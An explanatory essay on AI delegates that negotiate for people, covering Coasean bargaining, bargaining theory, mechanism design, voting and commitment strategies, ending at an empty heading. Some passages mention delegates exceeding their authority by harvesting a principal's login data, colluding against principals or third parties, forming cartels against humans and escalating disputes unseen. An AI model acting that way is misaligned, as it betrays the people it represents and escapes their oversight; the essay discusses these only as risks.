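# What happens when every person's AI delegate bargains for that person's values

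## What it means for AI delegates to bargain for people

An AI delegate is a software agent that negotiates for a person or organisation, called the principal, and can commit the principal to terms without asking about each step. It is usually a large language model with access to tools such as a browser, email and payments. Human delegates, such as lawyers with authority to settle a case, union negotiators and purchasing managers, have done the same work for centuries. People are beginning to hand some of it to software, and several writers propose that everyone should have an AI delegate for disputes with neighbours and city council decisions as well as for shopping. The other side would then have one too, so the value of the proposal depends on what happens when the delegates bargain with each other.

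An adviser does less than a delegate. *The Coasean Singularity?*, a chapter by Shahidi, Rusak and three other economists for a volume on the economics of advanced AI, separates a direct approach from an advisory one. In the direct approach, the agent carries out the whole task, including negotiating the contract. In the advisory approach, the agent might help a job applicant improve a résumé, which the applicant then sends. With an adviser, the person still decides. A neutral mediator, unlike a delegate, owes loyalty to no side and looks for terms that all sides can accept.

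A delegate owes loyalty to one side. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, take this standard from agency law, the law on acting for others, which imposes duties of loyalty, care and obedience and defines when an agent exceeds its authority. A delegate that used its principal's login to collect training data for its own developer would exceed its authority.

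An agent's loyalty depends partly on who supplies it. Shahidi and colleagues contrast a "bring-your-own" agent, which the user takes to every site, with a "bowling-shoe" agent, which the platform lends to its customers and may design to favour its own interests. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025) predicts that, by default, platforms will supply the first successful agents.

### A bar and its ten neighbours

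Suppose a bar would gain $300 from one night of late music, and each of ten neighbours would lose $20 worth of sleep and comfort. The local rule requires quiet unless the neighbours consent, so without a deal there is no music. That is each party's outside option, meaning what it gets if there is no agreement. A party's reservation value is the worst terms it would accept rather than walk away. The bar would pay at most $300, and each neighbour would accept no less than $20, which comes to $200 for all ten. Any total between $200 and $300 leaves everyone better off, provided each neighbour gets more than $20. The $100 difference is the surplus, the total gain from an agreement compared with everyone's outside options.

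An outcome is efficient if no change would make one party better off without making another worse off. Silence is not efficient, because music with a payment of $250, shared equally, is better for all eleven. Music is efficient with a payment of $201 or $299, and even with no payment at all. Efficiency is a weak standard, and it does not determine who should get the $100.

The deal can also fail. If nine neighbours ask for $20 each, the tenth can ask for as much as $120 before the total passes the bar's limit of $300. But the tenth neighbour does not know that limit. If the tenth asks for $150, the demands total $330, the bar gives up, and the talks end in impasse even though a deal was possible. This happens because of private information, which is what one party knows about its own values or costs and the others do not. Economists have proved that private information can block deals that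 would benefit both sides.

If the rule is reversed and the bar may play as late as it likes, the neighbours would pay at most $200 for quiet and the bar would want at least $300 to stop, so the music still plays. The rule changes only how much each side ends up with. The bar keeps its $300, and each neighbour loses $20 worth of sleep. This is the idea behind the Coase theorem, named after the economist Ronald Coase and his 1960 article "The Problem of Social Cost". In Medema's (2020) careful version, rational parties who can transact at zero cost will reach an efficient allocation of resources however the law first distributes the rights. Reaching the *same* allocation under either rule requires two further conditions. Roughly, an extra dollar has to be worth the same to people whatever they already own, and lack of money must not stop anyone from registering how much they care. The second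 condition fails if the neighbours have to buy their quiet and one of them would lose $20 worth of sleep but has only $5 to spare.

Zero cost is the condition that most clearly fails in real life. Somebody has to find the affected people, agree on terms with them and make sure everyone keeps to them. If the bar owner and the ten neighbours each spend an hour bargaining, and an hour is worth $10 to each of them, the talks cost $110, which is more than the whole surplus, so nobody starts them. The town instead sets an 11 p.m. curfew, which is easy to apply but wrong on nights when the music is worth more than the quiet.

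### What the proposals promise and what they concede

Seb Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind, argues in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, an essay written in a personal capacity, that AI delegates could bring these costs close to zero. He imagines a personal advocate that learns its principal's detailed preferences, such as tolerating loud music on Saturday but not Sunday, and communicates them to millions of other agents. In his main example, a household with an asthmatic child sets a price on diesel fumes on its street. A delivery truck's delegate compares this "clean air fee" with the cost of a detour and picks the cheaper option. When a neighbour in labour needs the same road to reach the hospital, the delegates drop the price to zero or below. Krier also expects weak parties to gain by joining together, since the delegates of 10,000 residents could instantly form a coalition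 and quote a polluting factory a single price.

To deal with the tenth neighbour, Krier also proposes that homeowners pool their delegates in a bargaining club. Each would privately enter the lowest sum they would take, and the software would turn the entries into one take-it-or-leave-it offer at a common price. He says honesty is then the best policy, because padding a number risks killing the deal and does not raise the payout. But if all ten neighbours must agree and all get the same price, the highest entry sets the price, so padding can raise the payout. If one neighbour enters $28 instead of $20, the total rises from $200 to $280, the bar still accepts, and that neighbour gets $8 more. As a back-up, Krier suggests charging chronic overbidders in proportion to the price they claim. This makes exaggeration expensive, but somebody with the authority to levy the charge has to set the rate.

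Krier acknowledges other limits. Somebody must first decide whether people have a right to make noise or a right to quiet, which he calls a constitutional choice that delegates cannot make for a society. He would start from existing law. In *Seb Krier on AGI, the Coasean Singularity, and EDM*, a 2026 podcast episode with Benzell and Fradkin, he suggested keeping the 11 p.m. threshold, so that the neighbour pays for quiet before eleven and the host pays for noise afterwards. Courts would still have to enforce the clean air fee against a company that refused to pay. A government can break its own bargains because no higher power enforces them, and Krier offers transparency and automated auditing as partial remedies. He also accepts that bargaining would not work against someone who intends to release a pathogen.

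Shahidi and colleagues share the premise about costs but are more cautious about the result. They expect delegates to replace human intermediaries in some markets and, more importantly, to attempt things nobody would otherwise have bothered to do. A delegate can run many negotiations at once and start very early, such as in January 2026 for a summer 2027 rental. It could also make better market rules practical. Economists have long known of deferred acceptance, a procedure that matches workers with employers so that no worker and employer would both prefer each other to their assigned matches. It needs long rankings from every participant, and few people will rank a thousand jobs. A delegate could draw up the ranking from a conversation.

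That assumes the delegate knows what its principal wants. Somebody selling a house cares mainly about price and speed, which are easy to convey, while a buyer may care about dozens of features and be unable to say how they trade off. Principals leave things out, and agents misread what they are told. The paper also describes harms that appear only when everyone adopts the technology. Once tailoring a job application takes no effort, employers receive so many applications that they find it harder to pick the right candidate. Sellers who face well-informed delegates may put more effort into making their prices difficult to compare. Each person can gain by adopting a delegate while the market as a whole does worse, and the paper treats the net effect on welfare as an open empirical question.

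The British government is funding research on this idea through the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which backs speculative science. ARIA's *Scaling Trust* (2026) is the founding document of the research programme. According to the call for proposals, *ARIA Scaling Trust*, the programme is part of an initiative with nearly £50 million of backing. ARIA wants agents to be people's "faithful representatives", and borrows the pollution fee from Krier. It adds ways to establish trust between strangers, mostly through cryptography and secure hardware. A borrower could show a lender a financial history and later receive proof that the lender had deleted it. One delegate could also let another read its code and simulate how it would behave, which no human negotiator can offer.

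ARIA separates this work on coordination from the problems of making agents capable and making them follow their users' wishes, and bets that coordination can advance even with "stupid" and "misaligned" agents. Perhaps it can, but even a perfectly enforceable contract doesn't help a neighbour whose delegate sold the night for $15 against their wishes. ARIA also worries that agents could use cryptography to form cartels against humans, that private information could leak, and that uneven access could increase inequality. It notes that some AI safety researchers would rather build advisers with no power to execute anything, and says this disagreement deserves more examination.

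### Better delegates for richer people

The most common objection is that the rich would have better delegates. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) divides the advantage into availability (whether a person can get and use an agent), quality, and quantity. Quantity matters because someone who can run a hundred agents can pursue a hundred options in parallel. Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues argue that this differs from earlier digital divides because agents compete with each other directly. They also say the gap could close if cheap agents give ordinary people expertise that only the wealthy can now afford. Pattison and colleagues cite early evidence that the weaker agent loses in negotiations, and doubt that this will be easy to fix.

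Krier replies that costs will fall until legal work that now costs $10,000 costs pennies, and that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's. Until then, governments or charities could fund a baseline delegate for people on low incomes, on the model of public defenders, or hand out vouchers. He would make the vouchers generous for democratic decisions and health care but not provide them for disputes over garage parking, so a quarrel about late music might get no help. But he also suggests the possibility of a general computing allowance that people could use as they like. On the podcast he added that better models probably bring diminishing returns, though he said he did not know this empirically. He also expects people to be better off with a delegate than in a world without delegates.

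The phone comparison is weak because delegates compete with each other. When two delegates divide a $100 surplus, every dollar one gains is a dollar the other loses, whereas a phone works just as well when somebody else owns a better one. Diminishing returns would solve this problem only if both delegates reached the point where extra skill no longer helped. Shahidi and colleagues also expect returns to flatten eventually, but they note that if performance depends on computing power, the price of a good delegate could rise with the stakes of the deal. A voucher therefore guarantees a person a delegate, but not one as good as the other side's.

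Krier's claim that everyone gains is better supported, but it depends on each delegate holding to its principal's reservation value. A neighbour with a reservation value of $20 whose weak delegate secures $20.10 is still better off than if they hadn't bargained, and the complaint is about the size of the bar's share. If the bar's delegate talks the neighbour's delegate down to $15, the neighbour is $5 worse off than with no delegate.

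### Prices and values

So far the parties have disagreed about money, or about something that money can compensate for. The neighbours and the bar owner can strike a deal without agreeing on what makes a good street. Many public disputes are harder to settle with money. Parents who argue over whether a school should ban phones or teach religion are choosing one policy that will bind every family, and most of them would be insulted by an offer of $50 to drop the subject. Their delegates could still trade, with one side giving way on phones in return for its preferred timetable, but there is no common unit for adding up the surplus. Settling such a question by willingness to pay would also give richer parents more influence.

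Krier distinguishes commercial matters from community values and proposes a mode of negotiation for each. Commercial matters such as delivery routes would go to economic negotiation, where the outcome depends on willingness to pay, and community values would go to democratic negotiation, where every person has equal weight. The two categories are hard to keep separate. Krier gives neighbourhood character as an example of a community value, but a few paragraphs later, when he discusses an ugly building in a residential area, he has the developer's agent look for the price at which every homeowner would consent. Residents may disagree about whether their street's character is for sale at all, and a price cannot settle that disagreement.

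Krier extended the idea beyond neighbourhoods, suggesting that every citizen's agent could discuss policy on that person's behalf and search for compromises with millions of others in real time. Benzell compared the extreme form of this to "Managed Democracy" in the video game *Helldivers 2*, where citizens fill in a questionnaire and an algorithm determines the policy. Krier agreed that a system in which agents infer everything and people do nothing would remove participation from democracy, and said that participation was worth keeping. He left it to individual choice, and to norms that have yet to develop, to settle how much people should delegate.

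Four outcomes are especially worrying. A party with a strong delegate may exploit people with weaker ones, by taking nearly all the surplus or by talking their delegates into terms worse than no deal. Delegates may collude in ways that harm a third party or their own principals. For example, the delegates of rival bars might settle on one low fee for every street in town. A dispute may escalate before any person notices, with each delegate answering the other's move with a more harmful one. People may also lose the compromises they now reach by talking to each other. A bar owner who hears about the newborn upstairs may decide to close early, but a delegate bargains from the wishes its principal gave it.

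## What bargaining theory and mechanism design predict

Suppose every delegate were perfectly loyal, understood its principal exactly and bargained as well as any other delegate. Economists have studied this case since 1950, and though they wrote about rational people, their theorems apply equally to software that pursues its principal's interests. The delegates' deals would favor whichever principal already had an advantage. The delegates would also miss some deals that both sides want, and these losses grow as more people hold a veto.

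### Dividing a known surplus

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, asked how much each of two people should expect from a chance to make a deal. He assumed that both are highly rational and equally skilled at bargaining, and that each knows the other's preferences in full. He then listed conditions for a reasonable answer. The two should never settle for a deal if another would give both of them more. If their positions mirror each other, they should gain equally. If they would pick a certain deal from a long list, they should still pick it from a shorter list that contains it. Nash proved that only one rule meets these conditions, which is to choose the deal that maximises

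(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

where u is what each party gets from the deal and d is that party's outside option.

Suppose Ann and Ben can share $100 if they agree. If they don't, Ann gets $20 from somebody else and Ben gets nothing. A 50/50 split gives Ann a gain of $30 and Ben a gain of $50, and the product of those gains is 1,500. If Ann gets $70 and Ben gets $30, their gains are $50 and $30, so the product is the same. The product is largest, at 1,600, when Ann gets $60 and Ben gets $40, because each then gains $40. Ann gets $20 more than Ben only because she had $20 to fall back on.

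Faithful delegates reproduce that difference. Even if Ben's delegate is as good as Ann's, Ben still gets $40, because Ann loses less by walking away. The same holds for the bar and its ten neighbours. If the bar needs the neighbours' consent to play music and they bargain as a single party, the formula splits the $100 surplus evenly between them and the bar. Each neighbour then receives $25 for a $20 loss and ends up $5 ahead. If the bar doesn't need their consent, each neighbour loses $20, so the right to quiet is worth $25 to each of them. Bargaining well enough to take the bar's entire share of the surplus would gain each neighbour only another $5.

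Need has a similar effect. The even division of gains in dollars assumes that each extra dollar is worth the same to a party as the last one. Suppose neither Ann nor Ben has an outside option, but Ben is short of money, so the first dollars matter to him far more than later ones. If his benefit grows with the square root of what he receives, while hers grows in proportion to what she receives, the formula gives him only $33 of the $100.

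A capability gap between delegates would break Nash's assumption of equal skill. Economists usually represent unequal skill by raising each party's gain to a power, or weight. With a weight of three-quarters for Ann's delegate and one-quarter for Ben's, Ann gets her $20 plus three-quarters of the $80 surplus, for a total of $80. The theory takes these weights as given, so only experiments can show how large they are for real AI models.

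### When each side knows only its own value

Ann and Ben always reach a deal because they know everything about each other. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) considers a seller and a buyer who lack that knowledge. The seller owns one object that the buyer might want. Each knows what the object is worth to them, and treats the other's value as a random draw from a known range, independent of their own. The two ranges overlap, so neither party can be certain that a deal would benefit both. Both care about their average gain in money and don't mind risk.

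A mechanism is a set of rules that turns what the parties say or do into an outcome. It is incentive compatible if each party does best by reporting its value truthfully. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that under these conditions, an incentive-compatible mechanism that produces a trade whenever, and only when, the buyer values the object more than the seller does must either make some people worse off for taking part or use money from an outsider.

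The theorem about honest mechanisms also applies to negotiators who bluff, because of a result called the revelation principle. Suppose both sides of a bargaining game have reached an equilibrium, meaning that neither could do better by changing strategy alone. A machine could then take both sides' true values as input, bluff on their behalf, and produce the same outcome, and neither side would have a reason to lie to it. The theorem rules out a fully efficient machine of this kind, so no equilibrium of a bargaining game can be fully efficient either, however clever the haggling. A pair of delegates is fairly close to such a machine, and the limit applies however many messages they exchange.

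*Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere, 2000) gives a proof that also shows where the shortfall of money comes from. Suppose parting with the object costs the seller $40, the buyer values it at $60, and either figure could have been anything from $0 to $100. One way to make both report honestly is to have the buyer pay the seller's reported cost, $40, and to give the seller the buyer's reported value, $60. Each party's report then affects only whether the trade happens, not the price that party pays or receives, so lying cannot help. But each side gains $20 from a trade that creates only $20 in total, so somebody has to supply the other $20.

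The organiser cannot recover its loss with an entry fee. A seller whose cost is $100 never expects to sell and would refuse to pay any fee, as would a buyer whose value is $0. The organiser cannot identify these people to exempt them, so it cannot charge a fee. A subtler payment rule would not help either, because any honest and efficient mechanism gives the parties the same expected gains as this one, apart from a fixed charge.

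The size of the loss depends on how the seller's cost and the buyer's value are distributed. Economists most often calculate it for the case where each is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The buyer's value then exceeds the seller's cost half the time, by 1/3 on average, so trade can yield an expected gain of at most 1/6. Achieving that full gain would take an outside subsidy of at least 1/6, as much as the gain itself.

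Without a subsidy, the parties can do no better than a simple auction that Chatterjee and Samuelson had already studied. The buyer and seller name prices simultaneously, and if the bid is at least the ask, they trade at the midpoint. In the equilibrium with linear strategies, on a scale of 0 to 1, a seller with cost c asks for (2/3)c + 1/4, and a buyer with value v bids (2/3)v + 1/12. They therefore trade only when v is at least c + 1/4. On a scale of $0 to $100, the seller with a cost of $40 asks for $51.67 and the buyer with a value of $60 bids $48.33, so they don't trade. A buyer with a value of $70 would have bid $55 and bought at $53.33.

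If g is the gap between value and cost, the expected gain is the integral of g(1 − g) from 1/4 to 1, which is 9/64, or about 84% of the maximum of 1/6. Seven out of every sixteen mutually beneficial trades are lost, but none of them is worth more than a quarter of the full range.

Even the 84% is achievable only if the parties walk away whenever an auction fails. In many failed auctions, the two prices reveal that a deal was possible, but if the parties expected a second round, they would shade their first offers further and the equilibrium would break down. Software with fixed code might keep to this rule better than two people would.

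### What skill cannot fix, and what could

Better delegates do not remove this loss, because it comes from each delegate seeking the best deal for its principal. A seller's delegate that asked for $40 would sell more often but earn less for its principal. In the model, talking is already free and instant, so the fall in transaction costs that Krier and Shahidi and colleagues expect would not remove the loss. But where nobody bargains today because it takes too long, getting 84% of the gains would still be a large improvement over getting none.

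The theorem also doesn't apply to some deals. If everyone knows that the seller's cost is below $45 and the buyer's value is above $55, a price of $50 always works. A delegate that predicts the other side well from data could narrow the ranges of possible costs and values until they no longer overlap. The same prediction would let it push the other party to the worst terms they will accept, so the deal would be more likely to happen but more lopsided.

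Larger markets also reduce the problem. Ausubel and colleagues report that with m buyers and m sellers in one market, the amount by which each trader misstates a value shrinks in proportion to 1/m, and the lost gains from trade shrink in proportion to 1/m². Ten times as many traders therefore cut the loss roughly a hundredfold. This makes the problem minor for buying a common phone model but serious for a house, a lawsuit or a quarrel over a fence, where each side has only one counterpart. Garratt and Pycia find in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* that even two parties can trade efficiently despite private information if they dislike risk enough or if their wealth affects their choices enough, and that realistic levels of both can suffice.

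Outside these gaps, some condition has to be relaxed. One option is verified disclosure, in which a delegate proves its principal's reservation value. A seller whose cost is $90 would gladly prove it. Silence would then suggest a cost below $90, so a seller whose cost is $80 would want to prove that too, and so on down the range. This could work for costs that appear on an invoice, but it does little for the value of a night's sleep, which no document records. ARIA's idea of letting one delegate read another's code could show that the delegate faithfully reports what its principal told it, but the principal would then have a reason to exaggerate to their own delegate.

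Disclosing information is risky when the other side doesn't do the same. A seller who reveals a cost of $40 to a buyer who reveals nothing should expect an offer of about $41. The trade happens, but the buyer takes nearly all the surplus. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) tests this arrangement in bargaining with language models, giving one agent full information and its counterpart the least.

A subsidy would also work, but in the uniform case it costs as much as the deals are worth, and people with nothing to trade would have a reason to show up and collect it. If participation is compulsory, a mechanism can elicit honest reports, produce efficient trades and pay for itself on average, but it leaves some people worse off than with no trade. Courts and arbitrators already impose compulsory participation.

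Splitting ownership weakens the motive to lie. Ausubel and colleagues describe a result by Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer on joint owners of an asset who want one to buy out the other. If two partners have values spread evenly between 0 and 1, an efficient buyout is possible as long as neither owns more than about 79%. A sole owner always wants to overstate the asset's value, but a half-owner does not know whether they will buy or sell, and overstating the value would help them as a seller but hurt them as a buyer.

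### Many parties, each with a veto

Now suppose the ten neighbours' losses are private. Each loss is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $40, so the average is still $20, and the bar still gains $300. The losses total less than $300 more than 99% of the time, so music is nearly always efficient. If the bar offers its entire gain, $30 to each neighbour, each accepts with a probability of 75%, and all ten accept only 5.6% of the time. All would accept 56% of the time with two neighbours and a gain of $60, but less than one time in a million with fifty neighbours and a gain of $1,500.

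Basing each neighbour's payment on their report does not solve the problem. If the music will almost certainly go ahead whatever one neighbour says, every neighbour does best to claim $40, and the payments total $400. Neighbours will report honestly only if a high claim carries a real risk of stopping the deal, and this must hold for each of them at once. Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, proved that under any procedure, when everybody must agree and their private values are independent, the chance that they agree to an efficient deal approaches zero as the number of people grows. Krier's coalition of 10,000 residents facing a polluting factory is such a case if each resident keeps a veto.

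Whether people overstate or understate a harm depends on who holds the right. *Property Rights and Efficiency of Voluntary Bargaining under Asymmetric Information* (Neeman, 1999) compares the two rules for a factory and the residents of a town. Residents with a right to clean air overstate their suffering to get more compensation, but if the factory has a right to pollute, they understate it to pay less towards buying the factory off. A resident who holds back a contribution is certain to save that money, and in a large town this hardly changes the chance of raising enough.

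People can gain by staying out of an agreement even when nobody has private information. *Mechanism Design for the Environment* (Baliga and Maskin, 2003) models communities that all suffer from each other's pollution. In an example with ten identical communities, a full agreement cuts pollution by 100 units and gives each community a net benefit of 10. If one stays out while the other nine agree among themselves, the nine cut 81 units and the outsider gets a benefit of 18 at no cost. Every community has this same incentive to stay out, so the agreement never forms and the total cut is 1 unit instead of 100. A loyal delegate would advise its principal to stay out. Baliga and Maskin conclude that some authority must compel participation when nobody can be excluded from the benefit.

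Small bargains do happen. Deryugina, Moore and Tol (2021) mention a colleague who offered neighbours brownies and money to stop calling the police about a college band, and one of the three did the same with pears. They add that nobody records such deals systematically, so we can't know how typical they are. Both deals also involved only a few neighbours, and in theory bargaining is most likely to succeed in groups that small.

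Several economists have looked for solutions that work in larger groups. Neeman proposes dividing the right itself. Suppose a single negotiation sets the bar's closing time, and the default is 11 p.m. A neighbour who exaggerates the harm collects more if the talks end with a later closing time, but pays more if they end with an earlier one, so the temptations to exaggerate and to understate offset each other. Krier's suggestion of keeping the 11 p.m. threshold has this form, though he proposed it for other reasons. The best threshold depends on how losses are distributed across people, but Neeman shows that if any threshold works, a whole range does, so lawmakers need not find the best one exactly. If none works, an arbitrator must force some people to accept the outcome, though well-chosen rights keep the amount of force small.

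*Pollution Claim Settlements under Correlated Information* (Pesendorfer, 1998) drops the assumption that losses are independent. Neighbours hear the same bass, so one who suffers badly has reason to think the others do too. A mediator can use this by paying people who claim a large loss only when everybody claims one. Neighbours with small losses think that unlikely, so they have little reason to exaggerate. With enough people, efficient outcomes become possible again. However, someone who does suffer would get nothing on most nights and a large sum on rare ones, and the mediator would need large reserves to cover those payouts.

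Battaglini and Palfrey study whether organising a large group raises its chance of acting together. Under the best scheme that keeps members honest, the chance of success approaches the same limit as it would without organisation as the group grows. But where that limit is zero, the chance falls much more slowly, so even very large groups can have a fair chance of success. This is the most encouraging result for Krier's coalitions, since delegates would be good at organising instantly.

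### Paying people to be honest

The best-known way to make honesty each party's best strategy in a group decision is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, which three economists developed between 1961 and 1973. Each party reports what every option is worth to it, the software picks the option with the highest total value, and each party pays for the harm its report causes the others.

The bar reports that it would gain $300 from playing music that night, and each of the ten neighbours reports a loss of $20, so the music plays. Without the bar's report, the neighbours would have had a quiet night worth $200 to them in total, so the bar pays $200. No single neighbour's report changes the result, so no neighbour pays. Reporting honestly is the best strategy whatever the others do, because the bar's price depends only on what the neighbours report. If the bar's true gain were $150 and it claimed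 $300, the music would play, but the bar would pay $200 and lose $50 overall.

If the software gives the $200 to the neighbours according to their claims, they will inflate the claims, so the money has to go to somebody outside the dispute, such as the town. The bar is then $100 better off and the neighbours are $200 worse off, which leaves the eleven of them together $100 worse off than they would have been with silence.

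Neighbours with a right to quiet would not join such a scheme anyway. To get them to join and report their losses honestly, the mechanism would have to pay each one the most they could have claimed without stopping the music, which is $300 minus the other nine neighbours' $180, or $120. These payments total $1,200. The bar contributes $200, so an outsider must supply the other $1,000 for a deal with a surplus of $100. Baliga and Maskin cite a proof by Green and Laffont that no version of the mechanism always balances its budget.

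Baliga and Maskin also describe a version in which the payments balance. It charges each party for the harm its report causes on average, given what everyone believes about everyone else. Honesty is each party's best strategy only if the others are honest too. The designer must also know how people's values are distributed, and participation must again be compulsory.

Collusion is a further weakness, and delegates that talk to each other could exploit it easily. Suppose two of the ten neighbours have their delegates claim $150 each while the other eight honestly report $20. The total for quiet is $460, which beats the bar's $300. If either inflated claim were removed, quiet would still win by $310 to $300, so neither claim changed the result on its own and neither neighbour pays anything. The two get a quiet night for free, and the bar loses more than the noise would have cost all ten neighbours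 combined.

In *Public-Good Provision in Large Economies*, Bierbrauer and Hellwig (2015) find a similar pattern for shared goods in very large populations. One person can hardly affect the outcome, so nobody has a reason to lie alone, and the group can reach the efficient decision within its budget. Coalitions can still block that decision.

### Choices without payments

Parents who disagree about phones in school would not accept cash, so payments cannot keep them honest. Suppose 45 parents want a ban, 40 want no limits, and 15 want phones at lunch only but prefer no limits to a ban. If the option with the most votes wins, honest voting produces a ban. The 15 do better by voting for no limits, which then wins 55 to 45.

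Other voting rules have the same flaw in other situations. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, covers rules that can produce at least three different outcomes when people may rank those outcomes in any order. It shows that honesty is always best only if the rule is a dictatorship, in which one person's favourite wins whatever the others want. Baliga and Maskin prove this by first showing that if lying never helps anyone, a winning option must keep winning as long as it doesn't fall in anyone's ranking. They then show that with three or more possible outcomes, only dictatorships have that property.

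When there are only two options, a majority vote gives nobody a reason to lie. But delegates looking for compromises would bundle issues together. Two yes-or-no questions, one about phones and one about the timetable, make four possible packages, so the theorem applies again.

The theorem shows that a voter can gain by lying in some situations, but not how common those situations are. Parents today rarely know enough about each other's rankings to work out which lie would help them, but delegates that exchange thousands of messages before a vote might.

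Some questions also have a natural order that rules out the awkward rankings. If each resident has a favourite closing time and likes other times less the further they are from it, no one can gain by lying when the rule is to choose the middle favourite. If the middle is midnight, a resident who wants 1 a.m. cannot move it later by claiming to want 4 a.m. The drawback is that the rule ignores how strongly people feel, so parents with a newborn count for no more than someone with a mild preference.

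### Wealth and shared moral aims

Payments reflect how strongly people feel, but they measure it in money. Suppose a bar stands to gain $100 by playing music at night. A surgeon would pay $200 for quiet, while a cleaner who needs the sleep just as badly can afford only $15. If their delegates report these figures honestly, one surgeon is enough to stop the music, but six such cleaners can't stop it because together they can offer only $90. Even a mechanism that gets people to reveal what they would truly pay does not show who suffers most. Most of the models here avoid this problem by assuming that a dollar matters equally to everyone.

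Individual bargaining also serves one class of values badly, even among people with equal wealth. *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), from Forethought, an organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, discusses things that many people want for moral reasons, such as less poverty in distant countries or an end to factory farming. The paper takes the term "moral public good" from Paul Christiano and traces the idea back to Milton Friedman.

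Imagine 1,000 people who each value a dollar spent on famine relief as much as one cent spent on themselves. Nobody gives alone, because each would give up a dollar for a cent's worth of satisfaction. If all of them give a dollar, each gets $10 worth of satisfaction for $1. Each would like this deal, but would slightly prefer that only the other 999 gave.

Delegates could offer everyone a contract that binds only if enough people sign, but Forethought finds this less promising than it sounds. A contract that needs every signature fails if one person refuses out of confusion or spite. One that needs 900 of 1,000 signatures gives each person a reason to leave the signing to others. If people decide independently and each signs with the same probability, the contract gets enough signatures only about 33% of the time, even though every signer would get $9 worth of value for $1.

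Larger groups can do much better or much worse, depending on how much each person cares. With 100 million people who value a dollar of relief at a tenth of a cent, the contract succeeds 99% of the time. If they value it at a thousandth of a cent, it succeeds about once in 100,000 attempts, even though each signer would still get $900 of value for $1. The model allows only one round of signing. Forethought spent less time on schemes with several rounds, where people can see who has already contributed, and does not rule out that one might work. Delegates could easily manage several rounds.

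A deeper problem is that people gain by not caring about a cause such as famine relief, or by seeming not to. Forethought imagines future people who alter their own values so that nobody asks them to contribute. Someone with a delegate can more simply leave the cause out of its instructions.

Forethought therefore favours spreading power widely and letting a government tax people to fund causes they vote for. Its main illustration divides $100 trillion equally among 10 billion people, who value personal projects 5 billion times as much as a shared good. They spend nothing on the shared good if they act separately and $99 trillion if they coordinate, while a single owner of all the money would spend nothing on it. This is a reason, besides fairness between rich and poor, to settle shared values democratically, as Krier proposes. However, taxation makes people pay for causes they do not share,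 and a majority might fund something bad, such as excessive punishment of wrongdoers.

The figures depend on strong assumptions. People must share some moral aims, and the value they place on each extra dollar must never decline, whether it goes to their own projects or to the shared good. If people instead give away a fixed fraction of their income regardless of what it achieves, as Forethought accepts they typically do today, coordination changes nothing. If each extra dollar of personal spending brings less satisfaction, one very rich person may fund more of the shared good than many people acting separately.

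The prediction that separate individuals give nothing is also too pessimistic about how people behave today. *Privately provided public goods in a large economy* (Andreoni, 1988) showed that if people cared only about the total amount given, the share who donate would shrink towards zero as the population grew. Real charity doesn't follow this pattern, and Andreoni concluded that people must have other motives. They may enjoy giving, or dislike refusing a neighbour who asks. A delegate that is told only which outcomes its principal wants has neither motive, and could free-ride where the principal would have given.

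## How choosing and instructing a delegate becomes a contest

So far, each delegate has wanted exactly what its principal wants. But principals choose which delegate to send and what to tell it, and they may do better with one that is less willing to compromise than they are. Suppose Ann and Ben have $100 to split and get nothing if they don't agree. Ann would take $10 rather than nothing, but she sends a delegate that cannot sign for less than $70 and cannot call her for new instructions. If Ben's delegate knows this, the best it can do is take $30, so Ann gains from sending a delegate with less freedom than she has.

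In the 1950s, the economist Thomas Schelling said that the power to constrain an opponent may depend on the power to bind oneself. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he recalls having the idea in graduate school and then seeing it at work in foreign-aid and military negotiations. In 1987, the economists Fershtman and Judd applied it to companies. When two firms compete by choosing how much to produce, an owner can gain by rewarding the manager for sales as well as profit. The manager then produces more, and the rival cuts back. But the rival's owner has the same incentive, and both firms end up with less profit than if their managers had pursued profit alone. When firms compete on price, owners instead discourage sales, managers charge more, rivals follow, and both owners gain at their customers' expense. Hard bargaining is closer to competition over quantity, because one side's toughness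 gives the other a reason to yield.

The gain depends on the other side knowing about the instructions. If Ann sets the $70 minimum secretly and Ben's delegate expects an even split, his delegate will still ask for $50 and the talks will fail. Ben's delegate must be able to verify that Ann set the minimum and can't withdraw it, since anyone can announce a minimum.

### Hard and soft delegates

Suppose Ann and Ben have $10 to split, and each can send a soft delegate, which yields under pressure, or a hard one, which holds out for more. Ann and Ben choose at the same time, and the delegates recognise each other's type when they meet. Ann's payoff comes first in each cell.

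| | Ben sends soft | Ben sends hard |
|---|---|---|
| Ann sends soft | $5, $5 | $3, $7 |
| Ann sends hard | $7, $3 | $2, $2 |

Ann does better with a hard delegate if Ben sends a soft one, and with a soft delegate if Ben sends a hard one, because she then gets $3 instead of $2. Each would like to be the hard side, but nothing in the game determines who is. In the symmetric equilibrium, they both choose at random. If Ben sends a hard delegate with probability p, Ann expects 5 − 2p dollars from a soft delegate and 7 − 5p from a hard one. These are equal when p is 2/3, and each principal then expects about $3.67. Two hard delegates meet 4/9 of the time, and these clashes destroy about 27% of the $10 on average.

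If two hard delegates get $4 each instead of $2, a hard delegate is the better choice whatever the other side does. Both principals therefore always send one and get $4 each, which is slightly more than $3.67 but less than the $5 each they would get with two soft delegates.

Language models already differ in toughness. In *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions*, Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2026) had ten small and mid-sized open-weight models play five games and concluded that "choosing a model is choosing a strategy". One game was Chicken, which has the same structure as the table. IBM's Granite 4.1 model with 8 billion parameters made the aggressive move in 96% of rounds, while the versions with 3 billion and 30 billion never did. The aggressive version scored worse, averaging about 70 out of 100 across opponents, compared with about 87 for the other two. But in a game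 about production quantities, one of the aggressive models scored highest. Experiments in which people write the instructions give a better idea of how much toughness helps or hurts in actual bargaining.

Mammadli and colleagues also assume that a principal does not see which model the other side has chosen. A principal who picks a hard model may therefore get the clashes without the concessions, unless the other delegate can tell from that model's behaviour that it is hard.

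### Misleading one's own delegate

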